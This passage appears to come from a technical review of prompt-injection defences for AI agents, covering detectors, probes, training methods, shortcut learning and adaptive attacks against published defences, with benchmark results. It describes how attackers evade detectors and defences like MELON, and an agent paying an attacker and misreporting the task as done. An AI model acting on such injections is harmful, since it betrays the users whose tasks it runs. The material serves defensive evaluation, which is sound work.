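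Jaiswal and colleagues tested five lightweight defences for small open models, including both types. The defences stopped straightforward attacks but consistently failed against long prompts that built up to a harmful request through a chain of reasoning. Many of the test prompts were ones a user would type into a chatbot, so the result is stronger evidence about jailbreaks than about hostile emails. A signature list is still worth keeping, because people reuse published attacks.

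### Classifiers

To build a classifier, developers usually begin with a pretrained language model such as DeBERTa, which already turns a passage into a useful embedding, and add a final layer that converts the embedding into a score $p$ between 0 and 1. For each labelled example, with $y=1$ for an attack and $y=0$ for benign text, they compute the loss

$$-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$$

The loss is small when attacks score near 1 and benign text scores near 0. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss across all the examples.

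The developers then need a threshold score above which the system flags an item. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set a separate threshold for each of several detectors, so that 1% of a collection of benign prompts scored above it. A probe is a kind of classifier that takes less compute to train, because it uses the internal activations of an existing language model as the embedding and the developers only train the final layer.

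Knowing how a classifier was built is little help in predicting which new attacks it will catch. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested two public classifiers, from ProtectAI and Deepset. Both were built on the same version of DeBERTa and trained on collections of prompt injections. ProtectAI's caught 8% of the injections hidden in documents and tool results, and flagged 4.2% of benign text. Deepset's caught over 99.9% of them but also flagged 82.4% of benign text, which makes it useless as a filter.

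### Training the agent to ignore injections

For the third kind of defence, the developers first run the agent on a task with clean data and record what it does. Suppose the user wants a summary of a supplier's email, and the agent produces one that gives the new delivery date. The developers then add an injection to the email, perhaps telling the agent to forward the contracts folder, and train the model to do exactly what it did before. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, write the loss for this supervised version as

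$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid H'_t)$$

averaged over many examples. Here $a_t$ is the action the original model took at step $t$ of the clean run, $H'_t$ is everything the agent has processed by then, including the injection, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives to that action.

SecAlign uses preference optimisation, which trains the model to prefer a response that does the user's task over one that obeys the injection. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts the task and gets a reward of 1 if it completes the user's task without carrying out the injected one, and 0 otherwise.

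The reward has to include the user's task. A chatbot can deal with a jailbreak by declining to answer, but the email assistant still has to read the supplier's email and report the delivery date. Training often damages the model's ability to do such tasks. In He and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training and about 16% after supervised training. They suggest that the model may learn to stop or refuse whenever the data it reads contains something that sounds like a command.

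A model trained on known attacks will probably resist attacks that try to redirect it in the same ways, including some with new wording.

### What theory guarantees on new data

Shai Ben-David and colleagues, in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010), proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do on data unlike its training data. Let $\varepsilon_0(h)$ be the error rate of a classifier $h$ on the training distribution $P_0$, and $\varepsilon_t(h)$ its error rate on the new distribution $P_t$. Then

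$$\varepsilon_t(h)\le\varepsilon_0(h)+D+\lambda$$

where

$$D=\max_{h',h''}\left|P_t(h'\neq h'')-P_0(h'\neq h'')\right|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'}\left[\varepsilon_0(h')+\varepsilon_t(h')\right]$$

$D$ measures the distance between the two distributions. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers of the type in use, between how often the pair disagrees on the old data and how often it disagrees on the new data. $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any one of these classifiers achieves on the old and new data.

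The bound follows from comparing $h$ with that best classifier, $h^*$. On the new data, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most $D$ higher on the new data than on the old, and on the old data they disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound, $\varepsilon_t(h^*)+D+\varepsilon_0(h)+\varepsilon_0(h^*)$.

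Training reduces only $\varepsilon_0(h)$. $\lambda$ can be large for a classifier that never sees the user's request. $D$ depends partly on the attacker, who chooses what the new attacks look like. The company cannot measure $D$ in advance because it has no sample of future attacks.

A large $D$ doesn't prove that a detector will fail, though. Suppose that half the emails are attacks, that every known attack contains both a stock phrase and an instruction to send a file, and that no benign email contains either. Detector A flags the phrase and detector B flags the instruction. Both classify every email correctly, so they never disagree. Attackers then drop the phrase but keep the instruction. A and B now disagree on every attack, which is half the data, so $D=0.5$ if they are the only two candidates. $\lambda$ is 0 because B still classifies every email correctly. The bound therefore allows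 both detectors an error rate of up to 50%, but only A, which now misses every attack, reaches it.

Biswas found something similar with real detectors. He trained a separate classifier to distinguish his baseline attacks from three other sets, one of jailbreaks and two of injections hidden in documents. It separated each set from the baseline almost perfectly, so by this measure (a relative of $D$) all three were about equally unfamiliar. But the detectors missed only 1% to 14% of the jailbreaks, compared with 69% to 97% of the injections in one of the document sets.

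The bound also applies to total errors, which are a poor measure of missed attacks when attacks are rare. If 100 of 100,000 emails are attacks, a detector that flags nothing misses every attack but has an error rate of only 0.1%.

### Learning the dataset instead of the attack

Detector A in the example learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with attacks in the training data but isn't what makes them attacks. Collections of prompts contain many possible shortcuts because people usually assemble them from several sources, many of which contain only attacks or only benign examples. If all the benign mail comes from the Enron archive and all the attacks come from a public contest, a classifier can score very well by recognising each email's source.

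Shortcuts show up clearly in AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign item, with ties counting as half. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose that every contest email in the training set has the label "Body:" before its text and no Enron email does. Suppose also that 80% of the attacks and 10% of the benign emails contain a request to send something. A classifier that only checks for the label has an AUC of 1. One that only checks for the request scores an attack higher than a benign email when only the attack contains a request ($0.8\times0.9=0.72$), and scores them equally when both or neither do ($0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9=0.26$). Ties count half, so its AUC is $0.72+0.13=0.85$.

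Training will produce a classifier that relies on the label. If the developers shuffle the emails and hold some back for testing, the test emails have the same labels, so the classifier still looks perfect. In the company's real mailbox, no email has the label, so every email gets the same score and the AUC falls to 0.5. The classifier that looked worse in testing would have kept its AUC of 0.85, provided real attacks and real mail contain requests as often as the training data did.

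Fomin, of the security firm Zenity, measured how much this matters for probes. He combined 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included jailbreaks, harmful requests, injections in emails and tool results, and ordinary text. He first tested the probes with ordinary cross-validation, which mixes all the datasets together. He then used leave-one-dataset-out testing, in which he trained the probes on all but one dataset, tested them on that one, and repeated this for each dataset.

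With Llama-3.1-8B as the underlying model, the AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 when the probe was tested on a dataset it hadn't trained on. Across four models, cross-validation gave an AUC 8.0 to 16.5 points higher (on a scale of 100). Part of this gap could come from Fomin's pooling of scores from separately trained probes, since a score of 0.6 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. But accuracy on individual datasets, which doesn't depend on comparing scores between probes, was also lower. For six datasets with an official test set, it dropped by 1 to 25 points when the probe had trained on nothing from that dataset.

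The Enron result matters most for the email assistant. A probe trained on other Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of Enron emails as attacks, while one trained without any flagged 17.4%. At the higher rate, a company with 100,000 benign emails a month would get 17,400 false alarms, even though the attacks had not changed. The probe also caught only 71% of the contest emails when it was trained on other attacks.

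These failures are hard to predict. When Fomin trained probes without InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of those injections and the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

To look for shortcuts directly, he used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features that ideally each stand for one concept. If a feature really indicates an attack, a classifier should give it a similar weight whichever dataset is missing from the training data. He therefore calculated, for each feature $j$,

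$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the feature's weight after training on everything and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight after training without dataset $i$. He called a feature a shortcut if it lost at least half its weight when some dataset was left out. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. The cut-off of one half is arbitrary, and other reasonable choices give figures from 14% to 56%.

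Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. When he removed the 14 shortcuts he had found on Llama, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. He also tried seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight. The best gained 0.7 points. The worst, which removed the directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, lowered average accuracy by 1.75 points. It raised accuracy by 21 points on the contest emails but lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Apparently, some of the information that identifies a prompt's source also helps a probe detect attacks.

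Leave-one-dataset-out testing is still quick for a probe, which trains in minutes. Any company that builds its own detector should do it, and should include its own mail among the datasets left out. But the result depends on which datasets are in the collection. If they all use similar methods, leaving one out is an easy test, and the detector may do worse in use.

### More attacks of the same kind

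Training on more attacks may not prepare a defence for unfamiliar ones. Automated tools can produce thousands of attacks, but these may all rely on the same few techniques, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished or presenting the attacker's instruction as an item on the agent's own to-do list.

Let $q_k$ be the share of future attacks that use technique $k$, and let $K$ be the set of techniques in the training data. The share of future attacks whose technique is familiar to the defence is

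$$C=\sum_{k\in K}q_k$$

This formula does not include the number of training examples. If attackers use ten techniques equally often, a dataset with 7,000 examples of three techniques covers 30% of future attacks, while one with 4,000 examples of five techniques covers 50%. More examples of a technique may teach the model to handle it more reliably, but they don't help with other techniques unless the techniques have something in common.

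He and colleagues compared two published attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections, rewarding it when an injection works. The tools were tested against two small models on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. Against Llama-3.1-8B, the numbers of successful attacks were much closer, at 1,783 and 1,671.

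The researchers then trained each model on each collection, once by reinforcement learning and once by the supervised method. They tested the trained models on 40 tasks from a different benchmark, using three attack methods not seen in training. The table gives the number of these tasks that the most successful attack method hijacked, and the share of 97 ordinary tasks that the trained model could still complete.

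| Model and training method | Hijacked, RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked, PISmith's attacks | Ordinary tasks completed, RL-Hammer's | Ordinary tasks completed, PISmith's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 55% | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 49% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 30% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 15% | 16% |

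The most striking result is in the first row, where the model trained on the larger collection was hijacked on 47.5% of the tasks, against 27.5% for the other model. But with only 40 tasks, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 40 percentage points, if the two results are treated as independent random samples. Training on the larger collection also gave worse results in two of the other three rows, but only by one or two tasks.

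The 47.5% also does not estimate how often such an agent would be hijacked in use. According to Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the undefended Qwen3-4B. Two of the three attack methods also rewrote each injection over about 250 attempts, so the figure reflects deliberate optimisation as well as the attacks' unfamiliarity.

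Another possible explanation for the first row is that the model that resisted more attacks may just have become more reluctant to act, since it also completed fewer ordinary tasks (55% against 61%). That wouldn't explain the third row, where the model that was hijacked slightly less often also completed more ordinary tasks, but a difference of one task is too small to need much explanation.

He and colleagues have more direct evidence that the tools keep producing the same kinds of attack. They had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of techniques. A second language model rated, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained the attacks in ChatInject, a fixed set that came from neither tool. If a tool kept discovering techniques that other attackers use, the rating should have risen as the tool's collection of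 successful attacks grew. RL-Hammer's rating levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-3.1-8B. PISmith's rating stagnated or fell after the first two of nine checkpoints.

A fall in the rating is odd, because a growing collection can't lose a technique it already contains. The researchers suggest that repeated attacks may crowd out rarer ones when the algorithm builds the list, so the rating isn't a pure measure of coverage. Even so, it is hard to tell from these results what the later thousands of attacks added. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by wording. RL-Hammer's developers reported that the tool satisfied its variety mechanism by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

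The researchers' own tool, PIPETTE, gets an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique it hasn't found before. Its ratings reached about 0.60 and 0.77. Zorz reports that off-the-shelf attacks then worked on less than half a percent of attempts against both small models, and that attackers who kept rewriting their attacks broke at most 10% of the 40 hard tasks. Qwen3-4B also completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62%. These results are encouraging, but they don't show how much of the improvement came from covering more techniques, because PIPETTE also uses a different training method, which makes the agent reason about whether an action serves the user's request.

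A company that buys a defence trained on "thousands of attacks" should ask how many techniques they represent, and how the vendor counted them.

### Missing new attacks with high confidence

An operator could have a person review unfamiliar attacks if the detector gave them middling scores. This would work if the detector were calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the items it scores at 0.02 are attacks, and so on for other scores.

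Biswas tested this on three released detectors, one from ProtectAI and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2. He set each threshold on ordinary benign prompts, as described above, and kept it fixed while he changed the attacks. He measured the confidence of the misses as

$$S=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}(1-p_i)$$

where $M$ is the set of attacks that scored below the threshold. An $S$ near 1 means that the missed attacks looked almost certainly safe to the detector. Wherever there were enough misses to measure, $S$ was between 0.99 and 1.00.

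This figure is less dramatic than it looks because the thresholds were so low. They ranged from 0.004 to 0.028, so any missed attack had to score below 0.028, and $S$ could not have been lower than about 0.97. Biswas acknowledges this, and adds that the missed attacks scored well below even these thresholds, at 0.001 to 0.007 on average. The detectors were just as confident when they missed 53% to 84% of the standalone injections in his baseline, so unfamiliar attacks did not cause the overconfidence.

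Even with those qualifications, a system that sends only uncertain cases to a person won't send these attacks, because they score the same as ordinary mail.

A standard calibration check can also miss the problem, because it usually averages the error over all items. Among $N$ items, $m$ confidently missed attacks can add at most $m/N$ to that average, so ten missed attacks among 100,000 emails would add at most 0.0001. On documents that contained scams or misinformation, the larger Prompt Guard had a calibration error of 0.06 over all items, which looks good, but 0.91 over the attacks alone. It still caught 78% of these attacks, because their scores were low but mostly above its very low threshold. Poor calibration makes a score misleading as a probability, but doesn't by itself make the detector miss attacks.

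The three detectors did worst on injections that override the agent's task without containing anything harmful, such as an instruction to answer in emoji or in another language. They missed 69%, 69% and 97% of these. To find out why, Biswas scored such instructions on their own and then inside a document. ProtectAI's average score fell from 0.52 to 0.07 when the instruction was inside a document, as it is in an indirect injection. Length didn't cause the drop, since the average score was 0.60 with 600 characters of meaningless padding and 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text. Prompt Guard scored these instructions near zero either way, which suggests that it reacts more to harmful content than to the presence of an instruction.

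He also tried a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-7B, as a judge, and it failed in a different way. At its fixed threshold it missed 81% of the task-overriding injections, but its AUC on them was 0.91, meaning it scored most attacks above most benign documents. The threshold was too high for this kind of material, and a company could fix that by resetting it on a sample of its own benign documents. ProtectAI's detector had an AUC of 0.42 on the same attacks, which is worse than guessing. Resetting its threshold on the benign documents made it miss 99% of the attacks. No threshold can help here, so the detector needs different training data or a different signal.

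The test used only 150 task-overriding injections and 60 harmful ones. All came from one benchmark, and none was an attempt to steal data. Some would do little harm, such as an email that makes the assistant reply in emoji. Biswas did test the attacks on an undefended model, where about 41% succeeded. The attacks that the detectors missed succeeded about as often as those they caught.

### A detector that did recognise new families

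*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, by Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), reports a much better result. Their detector, AdvGuard, looks for people who try to extract an application's system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. The researchers trained it on three of four attack families and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each family. It caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average and raised no false alarms.

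AdvGuard's method explains much of this success. It compares each new query with the earlier ones in the session and links it to the most similar one if the two are similar enough. Someone who keeps rephrasing the same request builds up a cluster of closely linked queries, while most ordinary users don't. A neural network then classifies the cluster from the strength and arrangement of its links. The network doesn't take the queries' text as input, so new wording makes little difference as long as the attacker keeps trying variations.

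All four families aim to extract the system prompt by submitting many related queries. One paraphrases extraction requests, one optimises them against a copy of a model, one trains an agent to write them, and one mutates existing prompts. Holding out one family is a good test of whether the detector depends on a particular tool's style, but a much weaker test of whether it would recognise an attack that has a different goal or needs only a single message.

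The experiment held out attacks, but its benign test prompts, though new, came from the same sources as the benign training prompts. Fomin's Enron result shows how much this overlap can lower a detector's measured false positive rate.

The test set was also balanced, with about 1,000 benign examples and 1,000 attacks. Finding no false alarms among 1,000 benign examples is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%. If 100 of every 100,000 items were attacks, that rate could mean about three false alarms for every attack.

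In a separate test, Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks from all four families into WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. AdvGuard still caught 98% of the attacks, but it also flagged 3.4% of the benign queries. About three in four alarms in that test were real, but if one query in a thousand were an attack, only about one alarm in 36 would be real.

The result still matters because it shows that a trained detector can recognise unseen attacks if it relies on something the attacker can't easily do without. TaskTracker's better results on the later contest emails also suggest this. Repetition isn't a reliable signal for the email assistant, though, because a stranger who wants the contracts folder may need to send only one email. AdvGuard's cluster analysis starts only after about 30 related queries, and its scope excludes attacks that arrive through documents or tools.

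## Testing a defence against attackers who adapt to it

Leaving a dataset out of training, as Fomin did, shows how a defence handles attacks that nobody wrote to get past that particular defence. But an attacker who wants the contracts folder can keep rewriting an email until the assistant obeys it. A company can find out how much work that takes by attacking its own copy of the assistant the same way.

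### How to run the test

The tester first decides what the attacker wants, what the attacker can see and what resources the attacker has. For the email assistant, the tester might choose the goal of making it send a file from the contracts folder to an outside address, because a program can check the outbox for such an email.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. At the highest level, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how any change to the input affects the output. At the middle level, the attacker sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs, and at the lowest, only the outputs. A stranger emailing the assistant sees even less, perhaps only whether the file arrives. The attacker's budget includes the number of attempts, as well as computing time or hours of human work.

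The attacker works in a loop: propose some injections, run each one against the agent, score the results, and use the most promising ones to decide what to propose next. The detector and every other defence have to be running throughout, or the attacker will adapt to a different system from the one being tested.

While every attempt fails, an attacker can't learn how to improve from a record of success or failure, so in one of their attacks Nasr and colleagues had a second model rate each attempt from 1 to 10. But an automated attacker can exploit flaws in the scoring. Against StruQ, a defence that trains a model to separate instructions from data, their attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. The researchers therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

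Suppose the test has $n$ scenarios, each pairing a user's request with an attacker's goal. Let $T_i$ be the attempt on which the attacker first succeeds in scenario $i$, or infinity if that never happens. The result to report is the curve

$$\mathrm{ASR}(b)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[T_i\le b]$$

which is the share of scenarios the attacker breaks within $b$ attempts. A single number from this curve can mislead. The final ASR does not show whether the attacker needed ten attempts or five hundred. The typical number of attempts before a success leaves out the scenarios that never broke, so a defence that resists most attacks but fails quickly on the rest would look weak.

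The tester should also report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes, with and without attacks in the data it reads, because an assistant can achieve an attack success rate of zero by refusing to open any mail.

Testers can easily stop too early. The defence DataSentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret phrase after processing suspicious text. The attack on it failed almost completely at first. Partway through, the attacker found a few injections that had some success and quickly refined them into one that beat the defence. A tester with half the budget might have called DataSentinel robust. A test can show that a given budget is enough to break a defence, but it can't rule out a successful attack with a larger budget.

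### Four ways to search for an attack

Gradient methods use the model's weights to calculate which changes to an injection would make the attacker's preferred output more likely. They come from research on image classifiers, where an attacker can alter every pixel slightly. Words can't be altered slightly, so the attacker has to round each ideal change to the nearest real token, which makes the method unreliable. It can also require a lot of computation. GCG, a well-known version, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to optimise a suffix of 20 tokens.

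RL-Hammer and PISmith, described earlier, both use reinforcement learning. In Nasr and colleagues' version, the attacking model had 32 sessions for each test item. It made five attempts per session and received the agent's response and a score after each one. Training then adjusted the model's weights to favour the attempts that had scored best.

An evolutionary search keeps a pool of injections and has a language model write variations on the better ones. The model's weights never change, but its variations improve because its prompt contains earlier attempts and their results. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 attempts per scenario, though the search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200.

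The fourth method is to have people attack the defence. More than 500 took part in an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran.

Adapting to a defence doesn't require much invention. The evolutionary search tried encodings, other languages, unusual formats and fake system logs, and the researchers noticed no completely new strategy. The search mainly identified which known trick a particular defence failed to stop.

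### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues applied these methods to twelve published defences, choosing the attack they thought most likely to work against each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. Both were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use simulated email, chat, travel and banking tools. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. RPO, which adds an optimised prompt to prevent jailbreaks, failed 98% of the time against the reinforcement learning attack and 96% of the time against the gradient-based attack.

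Three more defences train the model on known attacks. MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which rose to 96% under adaptive attacks. Adaptive attacks succeeded every time against both StruQ and the jailbreak defence Circuit Breakers.

The four detectors did slightly better. The search reached an attack success rate of at least 90% against ProtectAI, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor on an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 71% against PIGuard, another trained classifier.

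The last two defences, DataSentinel and MELON, rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. DataSentinel failed in every case. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request for a summary. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the retrieved text rather than the user. The search reached a 76% success rate without knowing this design, because some injections happened to work only in the real run. Once the attacker knew the design, it wrote injections that behaved differently when the task was to summarise, and reached 95%.

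The table gives more of their AgentDojo results. The fixed attack is the benchmark's standard template. The columns without a model name are for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the number of attempts is the median over scenarios where the search found a successful attack.

| Defence | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, search | Attempts | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
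| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |

These results make the jump from 1% to over 95% look less simple. The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with the MetaSecAlign model. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting only lowered the fixed attack's ASR from 30% to 28%, so even a static test would have shown that it gave that model little protection. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded against Spotlighting in only 47% of scenarios. The researchers expect a larger budget to raise this considerably, but they didn't test that.

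GPT-5 Mini is also the best example of how a static test can mislead. The fixed attack never worked on it, even with no defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A defence tested on this model with only the fixed attack would have got a perfect score even if it did nothing.

The Gemini agent defended by PIGuard had the lowest attack success rate of the defended Gemini agents, but it completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, compared with 74% when undefended. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would keep this modest advantage if it were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate. They still think detectors are worth having as one layer of defence, since detectors block some unsophisticated attacks.

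People collectively did even better than the search, succeeding in all 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. But a scenario counted as broken if any of up to several hundred contestants broke it, while the search had only one run at each, and its results vary a lot between runs. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two. A company that can hire one tester should probably run an automated search as well.

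Average success per submission is a poor way to compare people's results. On one challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the Prompt Guard detector running and 9.3% without it. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, but contestants differed greatly in skill and effort, and some may have submitted near-copies of an attack that worked.

The twelve defences don't include any that fix the agent's plan before it processes untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues left these out because the attack was certain to fail in most of their chosen scenarios, and noted that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks.

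### Whether anyone would attack like this

A company could object that nobody attacking its email assistant will have 800 attempts, a view of the agent's tool calls and the detector's confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, and a defence that fails after a day of attacks run on a GPU cluster is not secure by that standard. This is a good argument against a vendor that calls its product secure, but it is less helpful to a company that wants to know how likely a break-in is.

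*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker much less information. The attacker isn't told the user's request or which defence is running. It receives no scores, reasoning or tool calls, only the number of times each injection succeeded. For each goal, a language model gets six tries at writing a new injection. Before each try, it reviews a ranking of earlier attempts, which includes some published attacks as starting points, and guesses what kind of defence might explain the results.

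The researchers tested ten defences on agents running five different models. The table shows some of the AgentDojo results for GPT-4o-mini. The last four defences listed limit what the agent may do.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | ASR, fixed attack | ASR, AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
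| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

PIGuard went from stopping every attack to letting through more than a quarter of them. The attack success rate rose only slightly with more tries, from 26.0% with two to 28.0% with six and 30.8% with twelve. The choice of attacking model also made little difference. Telling the attacker why each injection had failed and giving it PIGuard's scores lowered the rate to 23.4%. The attacker concentrated on getting past the detector and wrote injections that the agent was less likely to obey. More information doesn't always make an automated attacker stronger, at least when it has so few attempts.

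Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls to a policy based on the user's request, held up well. The apparent improvement from 8.2% to 7.7% isn't real, because Ma and colleagues required every reported injection to be new, while a real attacker could reuse the old one when it worked better. The attacker also practised against a version of Progent that used a cheaper model to write its policies, and might have done better after practising on the real version.

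Progent's effect on task completion also depends heavily on the type of task. It hardly affected ordinary tasks on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn, a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the agent completed 6.7% of tasks with Progent and 46.7% without it. CaMeL stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini, but the agent completed only about a quarter of ordinary tasks.

AutoDojo has a smaller effect on some other models. Against PIGuard, its attacks succeeded 10.5% of the time on DeepSeek-v4-Flash, 4.6% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.8% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Even without a defence, attacks on the Claude agent succeeded only 1.8% of the time, so this test can't show much about what any defence adds. The researchers ran each test only once and treat only the large differences as findings.

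Each of the six tries gave the attacker more feedback than a single email would, because the injection ran against every test request that involved the same document. An attacker could gather similar feedback by sending each version to several companies that use the same assistant, or by buying a copy of the assistant. LLMail-Inject suggests that people will make that kind of effort when there is a prize.

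A company could respond by training its detector on the injections AutoDojo finds. Ma and colleagues think this is worth doing, but point out that the attacker can then run the same loop against the improved detector.

How much weight the adaptive result deserves depends on who is attacking. If a share $a$ of attacks come from people who adapt them, and the rest reuse old ones, the overall ASR is roughly

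$$(1-a)\,\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{fixed}}+a\,\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{adaptive}}$$

For PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini with $a=0.1$, that is 2.8%. Nobody has good data on $a$ for office assistants, and it will probably rise as the tools get easier to use. A company should therefore ask for both figures.

### Vague requests are easier to hijack

Ma and colleagues also divided the benchmark's requests by how much they leave to outside content. Some requests specify the action and all its details, such as a request to change an address to a stated new one. Others name the action but leave details to a document, such as a request to pay the bill in a particular file. The vaguest leave the action itself open, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list. The table gives the ASR for each kind on GPT-4o-mini.

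| Defence and attack | Action left open | Details left open | Fully specified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, fixed attack | 87.5% | 63.9% | 43.3% |
| PIGuard, AutoDojo | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| ProtectAI, AutoDojo | 45.8% | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Progent, AutoDojo | 8.3% | 10.1% | 3.1% |

In one case, a user asked the agent to pay a bill. PIGuard removed almost all of the fixed injection, a direct instruction to the agent to send money. But it let through AutoDojo's version, which gave the attacker's account in the payment details and contained no instruction to the agent. The agent paid the attacker and reported that it had settled the bill. Once a user has told an agent to act on a document, an attacker only needs to change the document's contents.

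The figures in the table's first column are uncertain because only four of the benchmark's tasks leave the action open. AgentDyn has twelve such tasks. With no defence, AutoDojo's ASR on AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini was 81.6% for requests that left the action open, 69.4% for those that left only the details open and 26.1% for fully specified requests, which is the same pattern as in the table. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 52.6%, 65.5% and 23.6%, so attacks succeeded most often when only the details were open. One of AgentDyn's three sets of tasks showed no clear pattern on GPT-4o-mini. The evidence that fully specified requests are safer is fairly good, but it is less clear that leaving the action open is worse than leaving only the details open.

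For the email assistant, a test in which the user only asks for summaries will probably underestimate the risk to someone who types "deal with my inbox". The test requests should resemble what users type, and the company should report the results for each kind of request separately.

### Two explanations for the gap

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, tried to explain why many defences pass tests with fixed attacks but fail against adaptive ones. They tested seven defences with both kinds of attack and recorded the highest attack success rate against each. On Qwen3-4B, the average of these rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Adaptive attacks reached success rates of up to 50.0% against PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign,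 the defences that had done best against fixed attacks.

The real gap is probably smaller than the measured one. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive ones on only 40, which they had selected as vulnerable. Some of the increase could come from this choice of cases.

Their first explanation is that these defences base their decisions on something the attacker controls. A detector examines the retrieved text, and MELON examines the behaviour that the text produces. None of them checks whether the agent's next action follows from the user's request. The attacker can therefore keep the same goal and change whatever the defence examines. For example, to get past a classifier trained on commands, the search rewrote the injection without imperative verbs. To get past defences that look for a disrupted safety routine, the injection instructed the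 agent to finish the routine before carrying out the attack.

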